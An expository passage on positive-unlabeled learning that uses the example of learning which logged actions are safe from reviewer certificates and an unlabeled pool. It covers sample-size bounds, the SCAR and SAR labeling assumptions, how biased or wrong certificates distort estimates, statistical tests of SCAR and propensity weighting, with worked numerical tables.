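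For example, one classifier might leave out 0.3 to 0.4 and another 0.6 to 0.7. If all the certificates come from values that both accept, either classifier could be the correct one. A learner that must never accept an unsafe action can accept only the three pieces that both classifiers accept. If it must also stay within the family, it has to give up one piece. The smallest is 0.4 to 0.6, which contains a quarter of the safe actions if they are spread evenly over the three pieces. Natarajan's proof that closure is necessary uses the same construction.

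A learner allowed to go outside the family could refuse every gap, but it would then accept only the exact values that reviewers have already certified. Refusing only the widest gap is no better, since that gap may be wide just because safe actions are rare there.

Later researchers let the learner choose a classifier from outside the family and make a few wrong acceptances, but as Lee and colleagues explain, the results remained mostly negative. Even classifiers that accept everything on one side of a straight line in a plane can't be learned from positives alone. Suppose a million kinds of action are points on a circle, so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. One kind is unsafe and makes up 5% of actions, and the others are all safe and equally common. After 200 certificates, the learner knows that at most 200 kinds are safe and can't tell which of the remaining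 999,800 or so is unsafe. If it refuses all of those, it refuses nearly every safe action, and if it accepts them all, it accepts every unsafe one.

A pool of 200 actions solves this problem. The unsafe kind turns up about ten times, and almost certainly no other kind turns up more than once or twice. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, use this idea to measure how much a family depends on the pool. They define the claw number as the largest h for which, however large a set of points one asks for, there is a set of that size from which the family can cut off any h points and keep the others. It is 1 for straight lines and for two intervals, and 0 for a single interval. If the claw number h is at least 1, the learner needs a pool of a size proportional to

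(h + ln(1/δ)) / ε

to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, regardless of how many certificates there are.

### Accepting as little of the pool as possible

In the two-interval problem, a gap with many pool entries but no certificates suggests that those entries are negative. It hardly matters how a classifier labels a gap with no pool entries. *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2002) analyzes the general version of this reasoning, the rule already described for separable classes, which picks the classifier that accepts the fewest pool cases among those that accept every certified case.

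The rule works without π because of a simple inequality. Suppose that the family contains a perfect classifier, which accepts exactly the safe cases and therefore a share π of the pool. It accepts every certified case, so it is one of the candidates, and the chosen classifier accepts no more of the pool than it does:

safe and accepted + unsafe and accepted ≤ π

The safe cases add up to π whether the classifier accepts or refuses them. Subtracting the safe and accepted cases from both sides leaves

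unsafe and accepted ≤ safe and refused

The certificates limit the right-hand side. Under SCAR, a classifier that refuses 5% of safe cases has only about a 0.004% chance of accepting all of 200 certified ones. So the certificates keep wrong refusals rare, and by the inequality wrong acceptances are rare too. A finite pool also adds some sampling error to both sides.

A family usually contains many bad classifiers, and the certificates have to eliminate them all. The number needed depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the family can split into accepted and refused in every possible way. It is 2 for one interval, 3 for straight lines in a plane and 4 for two intervals. Liu and colleagues proved that the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the certified cases and the pool each number at least a constant times

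(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

They did not look for the best constant, so the formula shows how the sample sizes grow but not how many cases an engineer should collect. Cutting the allowed error from 5% to 0.5% takes somewhat more than ten times as much data. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that the number of certificates can't be much smaller, because even with an unlimited pool, a learner needs at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε of them.

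Ordinary supervised learning needs labeled data in about the same proportion when the family contains a perfect classifier, so the unlabeled pool replaces labeled negatives without changing how fast the error falls. Unlabeled data normally help much less. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) conclude in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* that, when labeled examples of both classes are available, unlabeled data can't improve the guaranteed sample sizes without very strong assumptions.

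The guarantee limits only the total error, so ε has to be much smaller if unsafe cases are rare. If 5% of the pool is unsafe, an engineer who wants to be sure of accepting at most a tenth of the unsafe cases needs an ε of 0.5%.

Liu and colleagues also covered classifier families that contain no perfect classifier. The user chooses what share of safe cases the classifier should accept, for example 90%. The method picks the classifier that accepts the fewest pool cases while accepting about 90% of the certified ones. With enough data, the unsafe share of what it accepts is close to the lowest possible for any classifier in the family that accepts 90% of safe cases. In the three-type example, the method would pick the classifier that accepts types A and B. The user still needs π to calculate the unsafe share, which is 5.3% here.

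Finding the classifier that satisfies the rule can be computationally hard, and Liu and colleagues add that it isn't easy to know which share to require. In practice, they used an approximate two-step method to find documents on a given topic. To pick the likely negatives, they hid 10% of the labeled documents in the unlabeled set as "spies" and trained a simple text classifier to separate the remaining labeled documents from everything else. Unlabeled positives were likely to score about the same as the spies, so documents that scored well below the spies were probably negative. Over 30 datasets in which an average of about 18% of the unlabeled documents were positive, the method's average F1 score was 77%. The same kind of classifier scored 44% when it treated all unlabeled documents as negative.

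### Safe cases that reviewers rarely or never certify

The inequality does not depend on SCAR, but the argument that certificates keep wrong refusals rare does need reviewers to certify every kind of safe case sometimes. Mansouri and Ben-David measure this with a weight ratio r. For each region where two classifiers in the family could disagree, they divide its share of the certified cases by its share of the safe cases, and r is the smallest result. In terms of the propensity score, r is at least the smallest value of e(x) / c. They prove that the rule still works if r is above zero. The pool can be the same size as before, but the required number of certificates becomes a constant times

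(d ln(1/(rε)) + ln(1/δ)) / (rε)

If reviewers certify one kind of safe case at a tenth of the average rate, the learner needs at least ten times as many certificates. No method can avoid this requirement, because a lower limit of about the same size has also been proved.

If r is zero, the rule can fail completely. Suppose the pool is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Actions between 0.45 and 0.50 are unsafe, and the other 95% of the pool is safe. Reviewers never certify actions between 0.70 and 0.80, perhaps because their effects are hard to trace. They certify all other safe actions at a uniform rate. The family allows at most two intervals, so a classifier can leave out only one gap in the middle.

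| Values left out | Share of certified cases accepted | Share of pool accepted | Share of unsafe actions accepted | Share of safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10.5% |

All three classifiers accept every certified case, and the rule picks the third because it accepts the smallest share of the pool. This classifier accepts every unsafe action and refuses a tenth of the safe ones. Of the actions it accepts, 5.6% are unsafe, a higher share than if it had accepted everything. More data would only make the rule more certain to pick this classifier.

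All the certificates are correct, and the family contains the perfect classifier. The theorem doesn't apply because 10.5% of the safe actions have values between 0.70 and 0.80 and none of the certified ones do, which makes r zero. If certification were uniform and the chosen classifier correct, about 11 of the 200 certificates would lie between 0.45 and 0.50, but none do. A classifier that excluded that gap and accepted the values between 0.70 and 0.80 would have the same problem, because no certificates lie there either. An engineer could tell from the data that one of the assumptions is false, but not which gap is unsafe.

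If reviewers certify a few of the neglected actions, the problem shrinks slowly as the number of certificates grows. Suppose they certify safe actions between 0.70 and 0.80 at a tenth of the rate for other safe actions, which makes r 0.11. With 200 certificates, only two or three fall in that range on average. These split the range into pieces, and the rule chooses correctly if every piece contains fewer pool entries than the unsafe gap. Even with a very large pool, the rule chooses wrongly in more than half of samples with 200 certificates and in about 2% with 1,000.

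So far, every certified case has been of a kind that also occurs in the pool. Mansouri and Ben-David consider a wider shift, in which some certified cases may come from kinds of action that never occur there, for example because reviewers collected them from another system. A classifier can be perfect on the pool and still reject some of these cases, so requiring a classifier to accept every certified case may rule out the right one.

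The number of cases needed then grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, safe and unsafe cases are always at least 0.1 apart, at least half the pool is safe, and r is 1/2. For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, the researchers' lower limit on the total number of certified and unlabeled cases is about 110,000 with ten features and 18 billion with twenty, even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. They also give a method that works if the pool is large enough. It divides the space of features into small boxes, discards the certified cases in any box that contains no unlabeled case, and applies the rule to the rest. The pool has to reach all the boxes that matter, so its size also has to grow exponentially.

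### When no classifier is perfect

In the three-type example, no classifier can be perfect, because type B includes both safe and unsafe actions. If π is known, an engineer can still get as close as desired to the best classifier in the family by minimizing the estimated error from the previous section. But the sample sizes needed to get within ε of the best classifier's error grow in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and Mansouri and Ben-David prove that this is unavoidable. Cutting this gap from 5% to 0.5% takes about a hundred times as many certificates and pool entries.

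If π is unknown, no amount of data may be enough. Their proof needs only one kind of action. Imagine two logs that contain nothing else. In the first, 80% of the actions are safe, and in the second, 20% are. The features of all the actions are identical, so the certificates and the pool look exactly the same in both logs. The learner has to accept this kind of action or refuse it:

| Decision | Error in the first log (80% safe) | Error in the second log (20% safe) |
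|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20% | 80% |
| Refuse | 80% | 20% |

The best possible error is 20% in each log, and whichever decision the learner makes, its error is four times as large in one of them. Being told that the best possible error is 20% doesn't help, because it is the same for both logs. In general, a learner that doesn't know π can't guarantee an error below

max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

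times the best error in the family. The factor is 4 when π is 0.8 or 0.2, and 19 when it is 0.95. It is 1 when π is 0.5. The result applies to any family with at least two different classifiers. Irreducibility would exclude the example, since the safe and unsafe actions have the same distribution. Both mistakes count equally here. For someone who considers wrong acceptances much worse, refusing is the better choice in both logs, because even a kind of action that is 80% safe falls short of a strict cutoff.

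A simple method achieves this factor, apart from sampling error. It picks the classifier with the smallest value of

share of pool accepted + γ × share of certified cases refused

with γ = 1. In the three-type example, accepting types A and B gives 0.76 + 0.1 = 0.86, compared with 0.88 for type A alone and 1 for accepting everything or nothing. It therefore finds the best classifier, with an error of 12%, although its guarantee is only four times that, or 48%. The guarantee describes the worst case, and a particular dataset may be much easier.

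Setting γ to 2π gives the estimate from the previous section, apart from a constant, and reduces the factor to 1. If the engineer has only an estimate of π, setting γ to twice that estimate gives a factor between the two extremes. When π is 0.8, an estimate of 0.85 gives a factor of 1.125, an estimate of 0.9 gives 1.25, and an estimate of 0.7 gives 1.33.

### A pool that includes the wrong cases

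Lee and colleagues study the opposite of the problem of neglected safe cases. In their setting, the certificates are a fair sample of the safe cases, but the pool isn't a fair sample of the cases the classifier will be used on. In research on genes that cause disease, for example, the confirmed genes come from specialized studies, while the unlabeled ones may come from a list of all known genes, many of them irrelevant to the disease.

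They require only that the pool not leave out anything important. For any region S, its share of the real cases must satisfy

real share of S ≤ (1/σ) × (pool share of S)^(1/q)

where σ is a known number between 0 and 1, and q is a known number that is at least 1. If half of the pool comes from the right system and half from somewhere else, a region's share of the real cases is at most twice its share of the pool, so σ is 1/2 and q is 1.

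Choosing the classifier that accepts the fewest pool cases is unreliable under this condition. Suppose the system's actions never fall between 0.70 and 0.80, and those between 0.45 and 0.50 are unsafe. If the pool also contains many entries from another system with values between 0.70 and 0.80, the rule will again exclude that range and accept every unsafe action.

Lee and colleagues solve this by applying the rule repeatedly. Roughly, each round removes the pool entries that the last classifier rejected and looks for the best classifier on those that remain. The final classifier accepts a case only if every round's classifier accepts it. In the example, the first round excludes 0.70 to 0.80 and the second excludes 0.45 to 0.50. The final classifier therefore accepts three intervals, which puts it outside the original family, and they prove that no method restricted to the family can always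 succeed. The method takes about 1/ε rounds.

With this method, every family with a finite VC dimension is learnable, including straight lines. The number of certificates and pool entries it needs is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

For q = 1, this number of cases grows in proportion to 1/ε², and it is four times as large for a pool that is half irrelevant as for a perfect one. It is not known whether that many are necessary. A second version has bounded computing time but needs further conditions, including a known lower bound on π.

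A second round would also have helped in the earlier example, where reviewers never certified safe actions between 0.70 and 0.80. The combined classifier would leave out both gaps, so it would accept no unsafe actions and still refuse 10.5% of the safe ones. The theorem doesn't apply there because it requires a fair sample of the safe cases, but leaving out every large gap without certificates is generally the cautious choice.

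### Choosing which cases to check

All these results take the certificates as given. Mansouri and colleagues ask how many cases an engineer must send to the expert, who confirms a safe case with probability ω and otherwise gives no answer. Choosing cases at random requires many checks, because only safe cases can yield a certificate. Even if ω is 1, the number of checks must be at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ)) / (πε).

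If π is known and the family contains a perfect classifier, the engineer can do better by choosing the cases:

1. Discard every classifier that accepts clearly more than a share π of the pool.
2. Draw cases at random, but send one to the expert only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it.
3. If the expert confirms that the case is safe, discard the classifiers that refuse it. If there is no answer, keep them all.
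4. Stop when the remaining classifiers disagree on at most a share ε of cases, and use any of them.

The first step ensures, as in the inequality above, that no remaining classifier can wrongly accept many more cases than it wrongly refuses. The confirmed cases then reduce both kinds of error, although the expert never identifies an unsafe case. The number of checks is at most a constant times

ln(1/ε) × θ² × (d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω

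If every classifier in a set differs only slightly from a common one, the disagreement coefficient θ limits the share of cases on which at least two of them disagree. Reducing the error ε from 10% to 0.1% triples ln(1/ε), while the number of random checks would grow a hundredfold.

If π is unknown, the method first estimates ω by sending the expert cases that are almost certainly safe. It then narrows down π step by step. If the expert confirms very few of the disputed cases, most of them are probably unsafe, and the method lowers its upper limit on π. This adds a number of checks proportional to

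θ × (d ln(θ/π) + ln(1/δ)) / (π²ω)

which doesn't grow as the allowed error shrinks. The factor 1/π² is only about 1.6 when π is 0.8, but it is 100 when π is 0.1.

The theory assumes that no two cases are exactly alike, so it doesn't cover the three-type example. If one kind of case makes up a large share of the pool and the expert gives no answer about it, asking again may not help. The paper leaves this situation and families with no perfect classifier as open problems.

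The benefit also depends heavily on θ. For classifiers that accept every value below a threshold, θ is 2, and choosing cases carefully saves many checks. For the two-interval family, θ has no upper limit. A classifier that accepts everything differs only slightly from one that leaves out a narrow gap, but that gap could be anywhere, so together such classifiers disagree about every value. The upper bound on the number of checks is therefore infinite, and the theory does not guarantee that choosing cases this way would find a narrow range of unsafe actions any faster than checking at random.

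## How biased certification misleads the methods

Most of the methods so far treat the certified cases as a fair sample of the safe ones. But according to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most PU data suffer from selection bias, for example because the labeled positives were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A classifier trained on the certified cases may refuse too many actions or accept the most dangerous ones first, depending on which safe cases reviewers favor.

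### Four assumptions about who gets a certificate

From strictest to loosest, the assumptions differ in what may affect a safe case's chance of getting a certificate.

| Assumption | What the chance may depend on | A certification process that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Selected completely at random (SCAR) | Nothing | Reviewers draw log entries by lottery and can verify every safe one |
| Selected at random (SAR) | Recorded features | Reviewers open half of the small payments and a tenth of the large ones, and the log records the amount |
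| Selection on unrecorded features | Also features missing from the data | Reviewers certify payments from customers they know personally, and the log doesn't show which those are |
| Arbitrary shift of the positives | Anything | The certificates come from last year's version of the system, whose safe actions looked different |

Bekker and Davis proposed SAR in 2018 by analogy with "missing at random", a standard assumption in statistics about gaps in data. Under SAR, safe cases with the same recorded features are equally likely to be certified, but safe cases with different features may not be. Sometimes the rates are known, for example when a hospital has a fixed protocol for whom to test. Dividing a classifier's output by e(x) instead of c then corrects the bias.

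Departures from SCAR are easy to find. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, point out that people with health insurance see doctors more often and so are more likely to be diagnosed. Annotators are also more likely to label objects in the foreground of a picture than those in the background. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the example of drug side effects, which patients may report at different rates depending on their age or social position.

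A violation of SCAR can also appear as a difference in subclass ratios between the labeled and unlabeled positives. In an example from *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023), the labeled positives contain two subclasses in the ratio 30:70. SCAR holds if the unlabeled positives have the same ratio and fails if theirs is, say, 80:20. The paper calls such data "selected not at random", but the data still satisfy SAR if the recorded features reveal the subclass.

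Modeling may sometimes be possible even when selection depends on something outside the data, although Teisseyre and colleagues consider it impossible until the missing features become available. Suppose reviewers certify 40% of the safe type B payments from customers they know and none from new customers, and the two groups are equally common. The overall rate for type B is 20%, and dividing by 0.2 would still give the right probability. But calculating the 20% from the review protocol requires knowing the share of new customers, and the rate changes whenever that share does.

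With an arbitrary shift there may be no e(x), because the certified cases and the safe cases in the pool may have nothing in common. Learning is then impossible without some further assumption. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* lists changes over time, changes of setting and deliberate manipulation as causes of such shifts. The paper assumes that the negative class stays the same, and its methods also need a second unlabeled dataset from the certificates' original source. One of its examples is email with spam as the positive class, where spammers adapt quickly and ordinary mail changes slowly.

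When safe cases are the positive class, the assumption would mean that safe actions change while unsafe ones stay the same, which is doubtful if attackers produce the unsafe ones. The reverse is much easier to handle, because if only unsafe actions change, the old certificates and a fresh unlabeled pool form an ordinary PU problem. If both classes change arbitrarily, learning requires more data or more assumptions.

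### Three distortions of the same log

As before, let g(x) be the share of log entries with features x that carry a certificate. If every certificate is correct, g(x) = e(x) η(x). The ratio estimate of π, meaning κ calculated from the pool and the certificates, treats the type with the largest g as 100% safe. For any other type,

estimated safe probability = g(x) / (largest g)

The estimate is too high whenever e(x) exceeds the largest g. Under SCAR, this can't happen if some type is purely safe, because e(x) and the largest g then both equal c.

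Three kinds of faulty certification give very different results on the three-type example, in which 80% of the actions are safe:

| | Truth | Easy cases certified | Borderline cases certified | One certificate in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of π | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Type A safe | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Type B safe | 85.7% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| Type C safe | 33.3% | 0% | 100% | 63.0% |
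| Accepted at the 0.9 cutoff | A | A | C | A and B |
| Unsafe actions accepted per 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| Accepted at the 0.5 cutoff | A and B | A | All | All |

Reviewers certify half of the safe type A actions, a tenth of the safe type B actions and none of type C, perhaps because they review the simplest entries first. In a log of 1,000 actions, this gives 240 certificates for type A and 24 for type B. Type A makes up 48% of the log and 90.9% of the certificates, so the estimate of π, the share of actions that are safe, is 0.48 / 0.909, or 0.53. Some of the safe actions that reviewers skipped are therefore treated as unsafe, and the apparent share of unsafe actions rises from 20% to 47%.

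This does no harm at the 0.9 cutoff, because type A was the only acceptable type anyway. At the 0.5 cutoff, the classifier refuses type B, including 240 safe actions. It errs toward caution because the type with the highest certification rate contains only safe actions, so the largest g equals the highest e(x), 0.5.

Certifying easy cases is cautious only if the easy cases are the safest. Suppose that type B is the easiest to check, and reviewers certify half of its safe actions but only a tenth of type A's. Type B now has the largest g, 43%, so the estimate is 100% for type B and 23% for type A. At the 0.9 cutoff, the classifier accepts only type B, including its 40 unsafe actions. One assumption that Gerych and colleagues use to recover e(x) would exclude this case, because it requires that positives resembling negatives be less likely to be labeled.

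Suppose reviewers now concentrate on risky, borderline entries, as in the audit that opened half of the type C entries and a tenth of the others. They certify 48 type A actions, 24 of type B and 40 of type C. Type C makes up 24% of the log but 35.7% of the certificates, so the ratio estimate of π is 0.67 and type C actions appear certain to be safe.

At the 0.9 cutoff, the classifier accepts only type C actions. It accepts 160 of the 200 unsafe actions and refuses 720 of the 800 safe ones. Weighting a wrong acceptance nine times as heavily as a wrong refusal gives a total loss of 2,160, higher than the 1,800 from accepting everything. Safe type C actions have an e(x) of 0.5, but the largest g is only 0.167 because two thirds of type C actions are unsafe and get no certificate. The estimated probability that a type C action is safe is therefore three times the true value.

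The estimate of π is too low here, as it was with easy cases. Under SCAR, this would make the classifier too cautious, but it need not when certificates are biased.

**Wrong certificates.** In the last distortion, reviewers choose entries fairly but sometimes certify an unsafe action. Suppose that 180 of 200 certificates go to a fair sample of the safe actions and 20 to a fair sample of the unsafe ones. Type A has 108 certificates, type B 58 and type C 34, so the estimate of π is 0.48 / 0.54, or 0.89. The estimate for type B rises to 92.1%, above the cutoff, and 40 unsafe actions per 1,000 get through.

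Because no unsafe action is of type A, the wrong certificates all go to the other types and make them look more like type A. If reviewers certify unsafe actions at r times the rate of safe ones,

estimated safe probability = η(x) + r × (1 − η(x))

so the error is always toward acceptance. Reviewers certified 22.5% of the safe actions and 10% of the unsafe ones, so r is 0.44. Type B passes the 0.9 cutoff once r reaches 0.3, when about 7% of the certificates are wrong. If only 20% of the log were safe, one wrong certificate in ten would mean an r of just 0.03, and the probabilities would hardly change. What matters is how often reviewers approve an unsafe action they look at, which the share of wrong certificates alone doesn't reveal.

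Wrongly certified actions are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the unsafe actions, since unsafe actions that look safe are easier to approve. If all 20 wrong certificates went to type B, its estimate would be 100% and type A's would be 85%, so the classifier would accept type B and refuse type A.

### Allowing for wrong certificates

Wrong labels are common in some fields. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* gives the example of mass spectrometry studies of proteins. Software for these studies usually reports results at a set rate of false discoveries, such as 1%, but the true rate can be much higher if the software's statistical assumptions fail. Another example is social media users who "like" posts they don't like.

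Jain, White and Radivojac model the certified cases as a mixture, with a share β of safe cases and 1 − β of unsafe ones:

pₗ(x) = β p₊(x) + (1 − β) p₋(x)

This assumes that the wrongly certified cases are typical of the unsafe class and the rest typical of the safe class. If both β and π are known, the probability that a case is safe is

η(x) = π(1 − π) / (β − π) × (pₗ(x) / pᵤ(x) − (1 − β) / (1 − π))

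With β = 0.9 and π = 0.8, the first factor is 1.6 and the subtracted term is 0.5. For type B, the formula gives 1.6 × (0.29 / 0.28 − 0.5) = 85.7%, which is correct.

But the data don't determine β and π. Jain and colleagues show that many pairs of values fit the data, and they choose the pair that makes the two classes as different as possible. That choice is correct only if neither class's distribution is a mixture containing the other's. The three-type example fails this condition. The unsafe distribution doesn't contain the safe one, because no unsafe action is of type A, but the safe distribution contains the unsafe one, because reviewers find safe actions of every type that includes unsafe ones.

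Their choice therefore gives π = 0.7 and β = 0.79, and safe probabilities of 100%, 78.6% and 0%. This is too cautious, because it assigns every type C action to the unsafe class. If no type were purely safe but some type were purely unsafe, the method would instead err toward acceptance.

### Whether the data can reveal the bias

Suppose that an engineer knows that π is 0.8, perhaps from a random audit, and uses that value instead of the ratio estimate. The safe probabilities, π pₗ(x) / pᵤ(x), would be:

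| Type | Easy cases certified | Borderline cases certified | One certificate in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 152% | 71% | 90% |
| B | 26% | 61% | 83% |
| C | 0% | 119% | 57% |

Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so the first two columns show that the certified cases are not a fair sample. Equivalently, the ratio estimate must be at least π under SCAR, but 0.53 and 0.67 are below π = 0.8. With finite samples, a value slightly above 100% could also be due to chance.

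All the values in the third column are possible. Wrong certificates push the ratio estimate up to 0.89, but overlap between the classes would also produce an estimate above π. Even someone who knows π can't tell from these numbers whether a tenth of the certificates are wrong or some unsafe actions are of type A.

The check also misses some biased selection. Suppose reviewers certify 25% of the safe actions of types A and B, but 60% of those of type C. They issue 228 certificates, which cover 25% of type A entries, 21.4% of type B and 20% of type C. The average rate over safe actions is 28.5%. If π is known, dividing each share by this rate gives estimated probabilities of 88%, 75% and 70%, all of which are possible. The ratio estimate puts type C at 80% safe, although the true figure is 33%. In general, the check finds a problem only if some type has a larger certified share than the average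 rate for safe cases.

If π is unknown, none of the distortions produces an impossible value, because the ratio estimate sets the highest probability to 100%. For example, when reviewers certify the easy cases, 50% of type A entries, 8.6% of type B and none of type C have certificates. The log would look the same if reviewers had certified half of the safe actions of every type, and type A were 100% safe, type B 17% and type C 0%. The ratio estimate would be correct for that second log, because SCAR holds and type A is purely safe. The engineer could not tell which of the two logs they have, however much data they collected.

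In general, each type's safe probability can be anything from g(x) to 100%, because some value of e(x) is consistent with each possibility. Bekker and Davis therefore call learning with an unknown e(x) an ill-defined problem. Gerych and colleagues prove that irreducibility, or even a purely positive region, is not enough to determine e(x). Perfectly separable classes are enough, because every case of a type that includes a certified case is then positive, so g(x) equals e(x) for that type. When the classes overlap, determining e(x) requires an assumption about e(x) itself.

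### Tests of SCAR

Researchers have nevertheless developed statistical tests of SCAR, each relying on some extra information or assumption. A test could be useful because methods that allow for biased labeling have drawbacks when the labeling is fair. Teisseyre and colleagues compared one such method with a SCAR-based one on seven datasets where SCAR held. The SCAR-based method was faster on all seven. It was more accurate on four, including a set of small photographs (81.0% against 71.8%), and less accurate on two.

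Their test takes π as known:

1. Train a classifier to separate certified entries from the rest, and rank the uncertified entries by its output.
2. Use π to calculate how many uncertified entries are safe. Take that many from the top of the ranking and add the certified entries. This set stands in for all the safe entries.
3. Give imitation certificates to entries in the set by lottery, at the estimated label frequency, and measure how much their features differ from those of the whole set. Repeat this 300 times.
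4. Measure the same difference for the real certificates. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the lotteries gave a difference at least as large.

The researchers tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each feature, it takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the test adds up these gaps. When SCAR was true, the test using this statistic rejected it in at most 5% of runs on each of the seven datasets, as intended. With two of the other measures, the test rejected SCAR too often when it was true. With one of these two, it did so in every run on a banknote dataset because the stand-in set was inaccurate.

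The test's power, the chance that it detects a real bias, varied widely. In one kind of bias, the chance of a label depended on a single feature. In another, it rose with how clearly positive a case was, which is probably closer to how people label. The results for the recommended measure, with the weaker of two strengths of bias, include these:

| Dataset | Rejected when SCAR held | Rejected when labeling depended on one feature | Rejected when labeling favored clear positives |
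|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0% | 24% | 95% |
| Wdbc | 0% | 91% | 20% |
| Banknote | 4% | 100% | 46% |
| Segment | 4% | 40% | 6% |
| CIFAR10 | 5% | 41% | 5% |

On the CIFAR10 photographs, the test detected labeling that favored clear positives no more often than it raised false alarms. Failing to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence that it holds. Teisseyre and colleagues consider missing a real bias the more serious mistake, because methods that assume SCAR may fail when it doesn't hold, while methods that allow for bias remain valid even when it does.

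Their proof that false alarms stay within 5% assumes that the stand-in set contains exactly the safe entries, which is not true in the three-type example with fair certification. There, the test would add 600 uncertified entries to the 200 certified ones, taking all 360 of type A, all 220 of type B and only 20 of type C. The set would then have 40 type C entries. Reviewers certified 20 of them, but a lottery would certify about 10, give or take three. A measure sensitive to that difference would reject SCAR even though it holds. Their theoretical bound on the set's accuracy also becomes weak when π is large and c is small, as is usual for a log of mostly safe, mostly unreviewed actions.

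The test result also depends on where π comes from. In the log where reviewers certified easy cases, SCAR with π = 0.8 implies about 158 certificates on type A entries, 92 on type B and 13 on type C. The actual counts are 240, 24 and 0, so the test would reject SCAR. But if the engineer doesn't know π and uses the ratio estimate of 0.53, the stand-in set contains 480 type A entries and 48 of type B. Certifying half of them at random would give 240 and 24 certificates on average, which matches the observed counts. The test would then detect no bias, because the estimate of π already assumed that there was none. In the experiments, overestimating π often pushed the false alarm rate above 5%, because the stand-in set then included too many negatives.

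Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Positive and Unlabeled Data*, test SCAR without knowing π. They have contaminated medical studies in mind, where some supposedly healthy people have an undiagnosed disease, probably in a milder form than the diagnosed patients. Their model, written with safe cases as the positive class, allows the safe cases in the pool to differ from the certified ones:

safe density in the pool / certified density = exp(a₁ + b₁x)

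unsafe density in the pool / certified density = exp(a₂ + b₂x)

With several features, b₁x and b₂x are weighted sums of them. With this exponential form, the data determine π and both ratios once the user adds an assumption that identifies which of the two groups is the safe one, for example that most of the pool is safe. Under SCAR, the first ratio is always 1, so a₁ and b₁ are zero. The test fits the model with and without that restriction and rejects SCAR if the unrestricted version fits significantly better.

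In simulations with 15 features, 75% of the pool was positive, and the labeled and unlabeled samples were equally large. The test had these false-alarm rates at the 5% level:

| Cases in each sample | SCAR wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% |
| 3,000 | 5.3% |
| 4,000 | 5.6% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% |

When SCAR was false, the test rejected it in every run, even if the labeled and unlabeled positives differed in only one feature. But that difference was a full standard deviation, and the simulated data fit the exponential model exactly, so the results don't show how the test performs when the difference is smaller or the model is wrong. The model also requires the certified, safe and unsafe cases to cover the same range of features, so no type can consist only of safe cases. If type is the only feature, a separate coefficient for each type lets the exponential form fit any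 positive ratios, so the form no longer determines anything.

He, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior*, also treat π as unknown. They build several sets of likely positives instead of calculating how many uncertified entries are positive. Each set has a different limit on its false discovery rate, the expected share of negatives in it, and a lower limit gives a smaller, purer set. They then test each set for consistency with SCAR by bootstrapping, which compares the test result with results from many simulated samples.

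Running several tests makes a false alarm more likely, so He and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With five sets and an overall limit of 5%, for example, at least one set's test would have to reject SCAR at the 1% level. They prove that the share of negatives in each set stays controlled and that the combined test is valid. They report that it reliably distinguished SCAR from SAR on artificial and real data, and that choosing a method based on its result made the classifiers more robust.

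Unless π is known, no test of this kind can distinguish the two logs. Suppose a test rejects SCAR at most 5% of the time when SCAR holds, as it does in the log with uniform certification. Because the data look the same, the test also rejects SCAR at most 5% of the time in the log where reviewers certified only easy cases. A test can detect that bias more often only if its assumptions exclude the uniformly certified log, for instance by restricting how the classes overlap.

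## Correcting for biased labeling

Reviewers may certify some kinds of safe action more often than others. An engineer who knows these rates can remove the bias by weighting each certificate according to the rate for its kind. If the rates are unknown, the engineer has to make an assumption about how reviewers choose which actions to certify.

### Weighting the certificates

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, by Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, derives the weights. If reviewers certify one in ten safe actions of some kind, each certified action represents ten safe ones, nine of them uncertified. In general, a certified case represents 1/e(x) safe cases, of which 1/e(x) − 1 are uncertified. Treating every uncertified case as unsafe miscounts these. To cancel the error, each certified case gets a weight of 1/e(x) as a safe case and a negative weight, 1 − 1/e(x), as an unsafe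 one.

Write ℓ⁺ for the loss on a case if it is safe and ℓ⁻ for the loss if it is unsafe. For a log of n entries, the estimated error is

R = (1/n) × (sum over certified cases of [ℓ⁺/e + (1 − 1/e) ℓ⁻] + sum over uncertified cases of ℓ⁻)

A safe case gets a certificate with probability e and otherwise stays uncertified, so its average contribution is

e × [ℓ⁺/e + (1 − 1/e) ℓ⁻] + (1 − e) × ℓ⁻ = ℓ⁺

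An unsafe case never gets a certificate and always contributes ℓ⁻. Both contributions match those from full labels, so the estimate is unbiased. It doesn't need π, and if e equals c everywhere, it is the same as the unweighted estimator for a single log.

In the log where reviewers concentrated on borderline cases, they certified a tenth of the safe type A and type B actions and half of the safe type C actions. The weights are 10, 10 and 2:

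| Type | Entries | Certificates | Weight | Estimated safe | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 48 | 10 | 480 | 0 |
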